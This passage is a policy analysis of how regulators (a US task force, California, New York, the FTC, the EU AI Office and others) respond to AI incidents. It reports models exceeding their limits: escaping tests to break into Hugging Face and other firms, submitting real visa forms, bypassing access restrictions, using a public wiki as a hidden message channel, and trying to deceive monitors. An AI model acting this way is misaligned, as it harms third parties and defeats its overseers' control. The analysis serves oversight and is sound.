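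The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days run out in mid-February 2027. It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it did not discuss any new laws or rules. Michael is to build an early-warning system through which developers will tell the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems.

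Although the task force has no statute of its own, its members run agencies that have legal powers. Michael has said he would use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*.

The government had already used export controls in this way. A June 2026 executive order declared that the United States was not creating a licensing regime for AI models, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). The same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos and Fable models to all foreign countries and foreign nationals. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that officials feared military intelligence users in countries such as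 China and Russia could deploy them. Lutnick's stated reason was that a hostile state might use the models, and it did not depend on a misleading claim, an injury or a data breach.

Clayton, who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), may also borrow an idea from finance by letting leading AI developers set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). American stockbrokers have such a body, but the SEC oversees it under a statute. An AI version would have no such overseer unless Congress created one.

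### Twenty visa applications

The task force's first case arrived five days after Trump named its leaders. Anthropic had been testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that the model had not compromised its systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

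Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. The task force responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Its leaders called this "not optional", but they did not define an incident. They also did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report one (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

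Requiring immediate reports would have shortened the delay only slightly in this case. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about four months after the first application, and told the government by 9 October. A deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the time between discovery and report, which was much the smaller part of the delay. Earlier discovery would have required Anthropic to watch its tests more closely or the State Department to spot the odd applications.

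The visa case is some evidence that a security-led body can take an interest in loss of control even when no foreign enemy is involved and nobody is hurt. However, the model had misused the government's own systems, and the task force's statement stressed the need to protect them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls these behaviours significantly less severe than the break-ins the company had disclosed over the summer. The task force did not exist when those break-ins came to light, so nobody knows whether it would have reacted as strongly to an intrusion at a private company.

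### From warnings to incentives

The task force held its first formal meeting the following week. The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Bensinger (2026) reports in *Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* that on 4 November Michael promised that a list of all the laws that apply to AI laboratories would be made public "in the next week or two".

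On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). The 2015 law behind much of this information-sharing was due to expire in December (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026). By December the administration was relying more on incentives. A memo gave federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and eased liability for companies (Stan, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, 2026).

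Companies have good reason to want protection for what they report. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from tests. If anything a developer tells Michael's early-warning system could end up in Ferguson's case file, its lawyers will probably advise it to report as little as it can. Leniency may bring in more reports, but the government gives up some of its power to punish what it learns about.

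### What the state laws require

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by its potential to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
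3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the fourth covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It would have required reports of stolen weights, or of a model acting on its own, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of severe harm. Later amendments matched New York's definition to California's.

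| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Federal task force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | October 2026 |
| What to report | The four kinds of incident above | Largely the same | "Incidents involving their models" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | "Immediately" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Michael's reporting system, still in development |
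| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None stated |

California's 24-hour warning about an imminent danger to life goes to a suitable authority, such as the police.

If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of a leading American model and nobody had yet been injured as a result, the developer would not have to report the theft to either state. The visa applications would almost certainly fall outside both laws too. The task force wants both reported, but it has set no penalty for failing to report them.

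California's emergency office must review the reports that developers send it, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. It cannot fine a developer or order changes to a model, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

Large developers must also send the office, normally every three months, summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries may prove to be California's most useful way of detecting risks, because they cover models the public has never seen and developers must submit them even when nothing has gone wrong.

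New York's office will have some powers that California's lacks. Large developers must register with it, disclose their main owners and help pay its costs, and the office can write rules. As in California, the attorney general brings cases over unreported incidents.

### What each agency is likely to notice

New York's law is not yet in force, and California's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so the claims below about the states are predictions.

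The federal government has already given some indication of its priorities. Security officials can be expected to look for hostile states, stolen models and attacks on infrastructure. The export order against Anthropic and the November discussion about banks and energy companies both fit this pattern, as does the Justice Department's separate Super Intelligence Task Force. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the task force's purpose is to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology. All of these concern misuse, and a model that misleads its own developer, with no enemy involved, fits this outlook less well. If the science advisers' report treats model control as thoroughly as cyberattacks, this prediction about what security officials look for will seem too pessimistic.

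The task force may also miss some of the attacks it is looking for. CISA, the agency that normally works with the operators of critical infrastructure, is not a member (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with those operators as a result.

Emergency managers are used to sudden events with obvious victims. They would probably recognise an AI-driven blackout quickly and handle it well, but they would find it much harder to see an emergency in a model that deceives its developer a little more often each month. They also plan for earthquakes that may be decades away, however, so they do not ignore a danger just because nothing has happened yet. A good test will be whether the office questions developers about their quarterly risk summaries or just files them.

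A financial supervisor will probably ask who approved a model's release, whether the company followed its own safety plan, and whether senior managers heard about the problems. New York's Department of Financial Services has found unreported incidents this way. In 2021 Residential Mortgage Services, a lender, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the department's examiners discovered that it had not reported that an intruder had broken into an employee's email account. The lender had not properly checked whether the intruder had exposed customers' data.

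But the examiners found that breach because they inspect lenders' records. The RAISE Act relies mainly on what developers file and report, and does not set up regular examinations like those for banks. The department may therefore ask a financial supervisor's questions about AI without the inspections that helped it answer them in finance. It may also trust good paperwork too much, since the Financial Services Authority's formal risk scores gave little warning about RBS.

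### Secrecy and public learning

Anthropic's October report describes four kinds of incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on one of its own tools. The report does not name the affected organisations, partly because they asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

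Security officials have a strong case for this kind of discretion. Until someone fixes a flaw, a precise account of how an AI agent exploited it also shows other attackers how to do the same. Details of how a developer monitors its models could help a spy avoid detection.

Secrecy also hinders other developers, who need to know how a model failed before they can check their own. The public learned about the State Department and the Philadelphia police from officials there, not from Anthropic's report.

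California's arrangements will reveal even less. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The emergency office must publish an annual summary, but it can include only anonymous, combined figures and must omit anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are few frontier developers and the bar for reporting is high, a summary might contain only two or three incidents. Another developer could not learn what to test for from an entry such as "one case of model deception". A summary with no incidents could mean either that none occurred or that nobody noticed them.

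Some secrets need to last only until someone fixes the problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, usually gives a company 90 days to repair one before publishing the details. Governments could treat many AI incidents the same way, withholding the affected organisation's name and the technical weakness at first, and publishing an account of the model's behaviour later. This would not suit every report, since a method for making a biological weapon stays dangerous. But the visa case needed very little secrecy. Knowing that a model may look for the real website when a practice version fails to load would help every developer and be of little use to a foreign spy.

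## Two events seen by several regulators at once

Most of the cases so far reached one agency each, so it is hard to tell whether agencies notice different failures because of their own habits or because different failures come to them. Two events in 2026 allow a fairer comparison because several regulators looked into each, although their laws, countries and timetables still differed. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Around January, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced enormous numbers of sexualised images of real people.

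### Who noticed the break-ins

OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks when the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reported the incident first. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI said the following week, on 21 July, that its models were responsible.

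Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three other organisations. OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to search its past tests. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found problems in six, the earliest from April. If this is right, Anthropic went about three months without noticing one of the intrusions.

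OpenAI may also have missed an early warning. Its staff saw unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue, according to the Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026).

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports two more cases that came out in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September, researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a library of free software.

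No regulator appears to have discovered any of these incidents before others did. A victim reported the first incident, Anthropic found its own incident, and outside researchers exposed the attack on RubyGems four months afterward.

The EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the main incidents were already public.

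Mandatory reporting worked unevenly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU found out from a blog post could still be right, since the notice may have arrived at about the same time as the post or later. Bastians and Herbosch, who sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, think the AI Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

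OpenAI also filed a report about the Graz wiki. The Commission would not say when it received the report, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. The company filed no formal report about RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of that attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv notes that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be to qualify.

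### The FTC's demands

The FTC began its inquiry in the summer and announced it around the start of October. Two weeks later it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

The demands, each more than 50 pages long, were for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

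The list of subjects fits the FTC's usual test for deception. Marketing and privacy policies contain a company's promises, while records of incidents and safeguards show whether it kept them. Those records could also support an unfairness case. Testimony matters because documents may not show what executives knew when they approved a statement about safety.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's main way of winning money for consumers in court. The FTC's strongest tool against an AI developer is probably an order, which typically lasts 20 years and can require the company to run a security programme and submit to regular outside assessments. Such an order could change how OpenAI or Anthropic tests its models, but the FTC would first have to prove a violation or persuade the company to settle.

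### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result. Boone reported that the state also argues OpenAI's safety promises were false, and cites models that try to deceive monitors as evidence.

Under the argument about promises, OpenAI's liability depends on what it told the public, but it could be liable regardless of those statements if a court accepts that the attack was foreseeable and the safeguards were inadequate.

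California would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and continued. OpenAI could reply that unusual communications in a test do not make an attack on another company predictable. The state has not yet proved its allegations.

California's attorney general cannot order changes at OpenAI but has asked a court to do so. The court would have to define adequate safeguards clearly enough for OpenAI to follow and for a judge to enforce. The FTC lost its case against LabMD because it failed to do this.

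### What the AI Office asked, and when

Accounts of the AI Office's requests disagree about when it sent them, partly because it sent more than one round. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers, says the first letters went out on 24 August. Two days later, a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). 虎嗅网's date of 29 August is therefore too late for the first letters.

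The later round concerned the break-ins. After the Scientific Panel's special meeting on 9 October, its members contributed questions to requests about "recent loss-of-control incidents" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the two companies received requests in October, which fits the Commission's account.

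It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 30 or more companies sent letters in August. Cornelißen cites a report that the first letters went mainly to firms not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and both companies were in contact with it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had confirmed by 12 October that both had received requests, as had several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly judged those insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

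In her speeches of 9 and 14 October, Virkkunen said the first safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. The security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of and, according to the certification company Nemko, measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Office asked what access outside evaluators get and whether developers act on their recommendations. Another set of questions covered copyright and transparency.

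The AI Office's questions about the break-ins were more specific. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to report every instance in which their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a company can't safely ignore one, because a refusal or a misleading answer can lead to a fine. The AI Act also gives the AI Office the power to restrict models from the European market, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that it could not do so.

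In early December, according to Bloomberg, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies.

### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The Commission's case may depend on whether the AI Act applies to a model before its developer releases it. The developers' best argument combines three definitions that 虎嗅网 sets out:

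1. A general-purpose AI model does not include a model used for research, development or prototyping before release on the market.
2. The duties fall on a provider, which is a company that places a model on the EU market.
3. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use there.

On this reading, a model that has never left the laboratory has no provider in the legal sense, so nobody has a duty to test it, protect it or report its incidents. The Act also has a general exemption for research, testing and development before release.

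The general exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The attack on Hugging Face's computers happened in the real world, but it is hard to fit into the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition seems meant for planned trials, such as a hospital trying out new diagnostic software, rather than an escape from a laboratory test.

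The Commission offers a different argument, telling MLex that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing the model on the market. It intends to decide case by case.

The Act's introductory recitals give this view some support. Under them, the rules should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A break-in that exposed people's data would not fit that description. But recitals only help interpret a law and cannot create a duty that its articles leave out.

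The Act's notification rule is a further clue. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk. This can happen during training, so the drafters evidently expected some oversight before release. But the rule still applies to a "provider", so the developers' argument arises here too.

Suppose a developer repeats a security test on a model it already sells in Europe, and the model breaks into a bank. The Act applies because the model is on the market. If the same accident happens a month before launch, the bank suffers the same damage, but the developer may have no duties under the Act. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that the Anthropic tests involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model. If any of these was already on sale in the EU, the Commission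 would have an easier case over that model than over OpenAI's unreleased ones.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could then examine how a company assesses risk in general, including for models it sells, and use the escape as evidence without having to prove that the escaped model was on the market. Legal experts doubted in October that the Act reaches that far.

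Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that the Commission's case-by-case approach does not give companies "legal certainty". He thinks the EU should change the law if the exemption covers models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, thinks the Act already applies to an experimental agent once it leaves a controlled environment.

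The Act's duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the main incidents. A fine for conduct before that date would probably face a challenge in court. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to both companies two days before its powers began.

Consumer law has no equivalent exemption, so the FTC can compare a company's promises with how it runs its laboratory, whether or not the model is on sale. The specialist regulator asks better questions about the break-ins, but the FTC may face fewer legal obstacles to bringing a case.

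### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X, Musk's social media platform, made it easy for users to edit pictures with Grok. People asked Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs, and it posted many of the results in public replies. Some images showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to the 4.6 million that Grok had produced on X. The group did not see users' instructions, so it could not tell how many images were made from photographs of real people or with the subject's consent.

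X first treated the images as misuse by its users, warning that anyone who asked Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

### How each regulator approached Grok

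Communications regulators moved first. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, prevented users from seeing it, removed it quickly and protected children. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet companies block access to X.

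Ofcom's investigation covers X but not xAI. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate images made with the separate Grok app because of a gap in the law on chatbots. It could therefore ask X how it dealt with an image, but had less power to ask xAI why its model made one.

Malaysia's communications regulator and Indonesia's communications ministry temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Both restored access after receiving assurances from X. The blocks put immediate pressure on the company, but a regulator can block a service without learning much about how its model works.

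Privacy authorities started later but could examine earlier stages of the process. On 3 February Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into whether xAI and X's Irish company had used people's data lawfully and had designed Grok with enough protection against harmful images. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X's Irish company on 17 February. Its questions include the legal basis for using the data, the impact assessment and data protection by design. Both authorities can order changes and impose fines.

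The European Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. On 8 January it told X to keep its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened a formal investigation. It asked whether X had assessed the risks, including the spread of illegal images and harm to women, before adding Grok's features. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of worldwide turnover and can order urgent measures while an investigation continues.

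The AI Office had no enforcement powers in January. Even with them, it might not have been the natural body to handle the case, because non-consensual images are not among the four risks that every signatory of the code of practice must assess.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. California law prohibits sexual images of children and lets victims and prosecutors act against non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Bonta could therefore demand that xAI stop the images at once, without showing that it had made a false promise about Grok.

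The laws cover different steps in making and sharing an image. If a British user edits a woman's photograph and posts the result on X, Ofcom can examine how X handled the post, while the privacy authority can examine how Grok used the photograph. If the user instead makes the image in the separate Grok app and sends it privately to a friend, Ofcom may have no case, but the privacy authority still has one. If that image shows an invented person, the privacy authority probably has no case either.

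None of these five authorities had fined X or xAI by the end of February. Grok had changed by then, but so many governments and campaigners had been pressing X that it is impossible to credit any one agency. The changes were also incomplete, since Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok would still produce sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects did not consent. The EU's December ban on AI systems that make such images later closed part of the gap.

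### The agencies compared

The table covers the main inquiries into each event.

| Agency | How it learned | Legal hook | Main questions | Possible remedy | Formal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Break-ins** | | | | | |
| FTC | Company disclosures and press | Deceptive or unfair practice | Incidents, safeguards, marketing, privacy policies | Long-term order with outside assessments | Subpoenas and demands for testimony, October 2026 |
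| AI Office | Company notices, press, researchers | Duties of providers of systemic-risk models | All containment breaches, effects on the EU, security, monitoring | Model evaluation, restriction or recall; fine | First requests, 24 August 2026; replies under assessment in December |
| California attorney general | Company disclosures and press | Inadequate safeguards; false promises | Whether the attack was foreseeable and the promises true | Changes ordered by a court | Lawsuit, 16 November 2026 |
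| **Grok images** | | | | | |
| Ofcom | Public posts and press | Platform's duties over illegal content | Risk assessment, removal, protection of children | Fine; blocking through a court | Investigation, 12 January 2026 |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Public posts and press | Processing of personal data | Lawful use of data; safeguards in Grok's design | Order to change processing; fine | Investigations, 3 February 2026 |
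| Irish Data Protection Commission | Public posts and press | Processing of personal data | Legal basis, impact assessment, design | Order to change processing; fine | Inquiry, 17 February 2026 |
| European Commission, platform team | Public posts and press | Risk duties of very large platforms | Risk assessment before Grok's launch on X | Urgent measures; fine | Investigation, 26 January 2026 |
| California attorney general | Public posts and press | State laws on sexual images | Whether xAI enabled illegal images | Changes and penalties ordered by a court | Cease-and-desist letter, 16 January 2026 |

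Regulators acted much faster on the images than on the break-ins. Ofcom opened its investigation within about three weeks of the first wave. The AI Office sent its first requests 34 days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, and those requests covered much more than the break-ins. The FTC confirmed its subpoenas after 86 days, and California sued after 118.

California's attorney general handled both events, so a difference in agency cannot explain why the OpenAI case took longer. Anyone could see the Grok images, and state law already covered the harm. To sue OpenAI, the state needed an account of what had happened inside the company, and much of that account came from OpenAI. The state also needed a legal theory about why the company should have prevented what happened.

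The agencies' questions about the break-ins also overlapped more than the predictions implied. The FTC, the AI Office and California all asked about loss of control and the companies' safeguards. The AI Office paid more attention than the other two to the more technical questions, about outside evaluators, theft by other AI systems and whether people can still monitor new models. This matches the prediction that a dedicated body would focus more on such matters.

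In the Grok case, each agency's legal remit shaped its questions more visibly. The communications regulator asked about the display and removal of images, and the privacy authorities asked about the use of photographs. Together, these inquiries cover more of the problem than any one would alone.

The regulators investigated the companies even though users had typed the requests for the Grok images. They were right not to accept X's first account, which described the problem only as misuse. A company that makes a harmful act easy, fast and public has some responsibility for how often people do it. But Grok did roughly what users asked and what its developer allowed, so we can learn little from the case about a model that ignores its instructions.

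The regulators paid more attention to deception by the companies than to deception by the models. The FTC asked for marketing documents, and California challenged OpenAI's promises. California and the AI Office touched on model deception when they raised attempts to evade monitors and the difficulty of monitoring new models. Both did so as part of a larger question about safeguards.

The Grok case gave a smaller reason not to take a model's account of itself at face value. When a user asked Grok to apologise for sexualised images of children, it wrote an apology, and some news outlets reported this as if xAI had admitted fault. When another user asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, Grok wrote one. Neither answer was evidence of what xAI knew or intended.

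### The question no agency asked

None of the published questions covers how many similar incidents the companies have failed to detect. The AI Office came closest when it asked about the difficulty of monitoring and demanded every instance in which a model had breached containment, but a company can list only the breaches it knows about. The full FTC demands run to more than 50 pages and may contain a question about missed incidents, but the published summaries do not mention one.

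Some of the known failures took months to surface, so a developer with poor monitoring could honestly give the AI Office a shorter list than a careful rival would.

A regulator could estimate the number of missed breaches by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose that the developer's team finds 12 breaches, an outside team finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The outside team has found half of the developer's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all breaches. The total would then be about

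12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

The two teams have found 16 different breaches between them, so about four remain undiscovered.

This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that every breach is about equally easy to find. The second assumption fails if a model hides some breaches well, because both teams will then tend to miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too low. A regulator could also ask the developer to plant staged breaches in its records and count how many its monitors catch, although staged breaches may be easier to spot than real ones.

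The Grok inquiries had a similar blind spot. The estimate of 3 million images covered what Grok produced on X, where outsiders could collect and count the posts, but not images that people made in the separate app and kept or shared privately. Counting those would require records from xAI, and the published descriptions of the inquiries do not show any authority asking for a count.

Three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a related proposal in an open letter to EU leaders in November. They pointed out that the strictest duties in the AI Act rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including companies' test results. To find breaches that a developer has missed, the AI Office would need access to the model, the developer's test records, and enough skilled people to search them.

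## Whether the agency matters more than its law, leadership and budget

The FTC, the AI Office and California all asked about loss of control after the break-ins, despite their different laws and histories. A sceptic could conclude that the institutional home of AI oversight matters much less than it seems.

### The case against the agency explanation

A privacy authority asks about personal data because its statute covers it, and the FTC asks for marketing documents because Congress told it to police misleading claims. Within the limits of the law, an agency's leaders set its priorities, its budget limits the number of cases, and the news often determines the timing. Someone who had read the statute, the chairman's speeches and the news could therefore predict an agency's next inquiry fairly well without knowing anything about its staff or traditions.

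On this view, "culture" adds little, and it too easily explains whatever an agency does. If a privacy authority investigates a data leak, people can attribute that to its culture, but if it investigates a chatbot's false statements instead, they can say its culture was broader than they had thought.

Much of the evidence fits the sceptic's account. The Garante learned of the ChatGPT leak from the press, and 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. British ministers removed bias from the AI Security Institute's agenda by announcement.

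A legislature choosing between existing agencies may not need to know whether the agency matters more than its law, leadership and budget, because each agency comes with its own law, staff and detection channels. The question matters when a legislature wants to change one part and keep the rest. If the law mostly determines which risks an agency notices, Congress could give almost any agency a duty to look for deception by AI models and expect similar results. If an agency's habits matter too, it could neglect the new duty, as the Forest Service neglected wildlife.

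Two comparisons could help settle this. One is to follow a single agency as its leaders and the times change. If habits matter, it should keep asking much the same questions. The other is to compare agencies that enforce the same law, which should bring different cases if their habits differ.

### The FTC's questions in 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, the FTC, then chaired by Lina Khan, sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand (The Star, *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements*, 2023). An advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked for an investigation on 30 March, the same day as Italy's order against ChatGPT. The group added to its complaint days before the demand became public (Logan, *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*, 2023).

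The FTC's demand to OpenAI contained 49 questions and called for 17 kinds of document. According to Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), the FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data or harmed consumers, including by damaging their reputations. It asked how OpenAI dealt with false or disparaging statements about real people, and whether it treated public figures differently. The FTC also asked about the March 2023 bug that exposed users' chat titles.

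In October 2026, the FTC under Andrew Ferguson sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their full text is not public. The description below comes from an unnamed source quoted in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

| Subject | 2023 demand to OpenAI | 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Claims about what the products could do and how accurate they were | Marketing materials |
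| Privacy | Personal data in training; users' control over their data | Privacy policies |
| Security | The March 2023 leak; attacks that trick a model into ignoring its rules | Security incidents |
| Safety | Checks before launch; complaints about "safety challenges" | Safety incidents and safeguards |
| False statements about people | Complaints, tests and corrections | Not mentioned in the published account |

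The same broad subjects appear in both years. The FTC was even interested in dangerous capabilities in 2023. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* traces the phrase "safety challenges" to OpenAI's report on its GPT-4 model, which listed weapons and finding software flaws alongside invented facts and bias. However, the FTC asked about complaints that OpenAI had received, and a model that broke out of a private test would not have produced any.

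The sceptic can explain the FTC's and the Garante's questions by current events and the agencies' statutes, without mentioning culture. In 2023 the FTC concentrated on a leak and on false statements, and three years later on models that had broken into other organisations. The Garante was investigating the same leak and the same kind of false statement in 2023, under a different law. The two agencies' questions overlapped where the events were the same and differed mainly where the statutes did, with the Garante asking about the legal basis for using data and the FTC asking about advertising.

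But too much changed between 2023 and 2026 for this comparison to settle the matter. The FTC had a new chairman, and AI models had become far more capable. Khan's FTC could not have investigated break-ins by AI agents, because none had happened yet.

### The Rytr order and its reversal

The case of Rytr, the company whose writing tool could produce customer reviews, is a better test because the facts and the statute stayed the same while the FTC's leadership changed.

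The tool could write 43 kinds of text, including emails and story plots. From April 2021, users could also enter a few keywords, choose a tone and get a draft review. The FTC objected that the drafts contained specific details the user had not supplied, so a published draft would almost certainly be false. According to the complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews.

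The FTC alleged that Rytr had given other people the means to deceive consumers, and that its review service was itself an unfair practice. Rytr agreed to settle, and on 16 December 2024 the FTC's majority approved a 20-year order that banned the company from selling any service for generating reviews.

Ferguson and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented. In the dissent printed with the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Holyoak pointed out that the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted a single draft. She also thought drafts could help honest customers. For example, a draft that mentioned shedding might remind someone reviewing a dog shampoo that their own dog had been shedding more. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and any other tool someone might use to write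 a false advertisement.

Senator Ted Cruz had made a similar argument in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023). He attacked the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and said that the agency had traditionally dealt with the harmful use of products, not their design. He compared its approach to regulating the design of mobile phones to stop unwanted sales calls.

Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or remove any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the FTC set aside the Rytr order, which was meant to last 20 years, after just over one. This was its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. By then only two of the commission's five seats were filled, both by Republicans, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent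 Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes.

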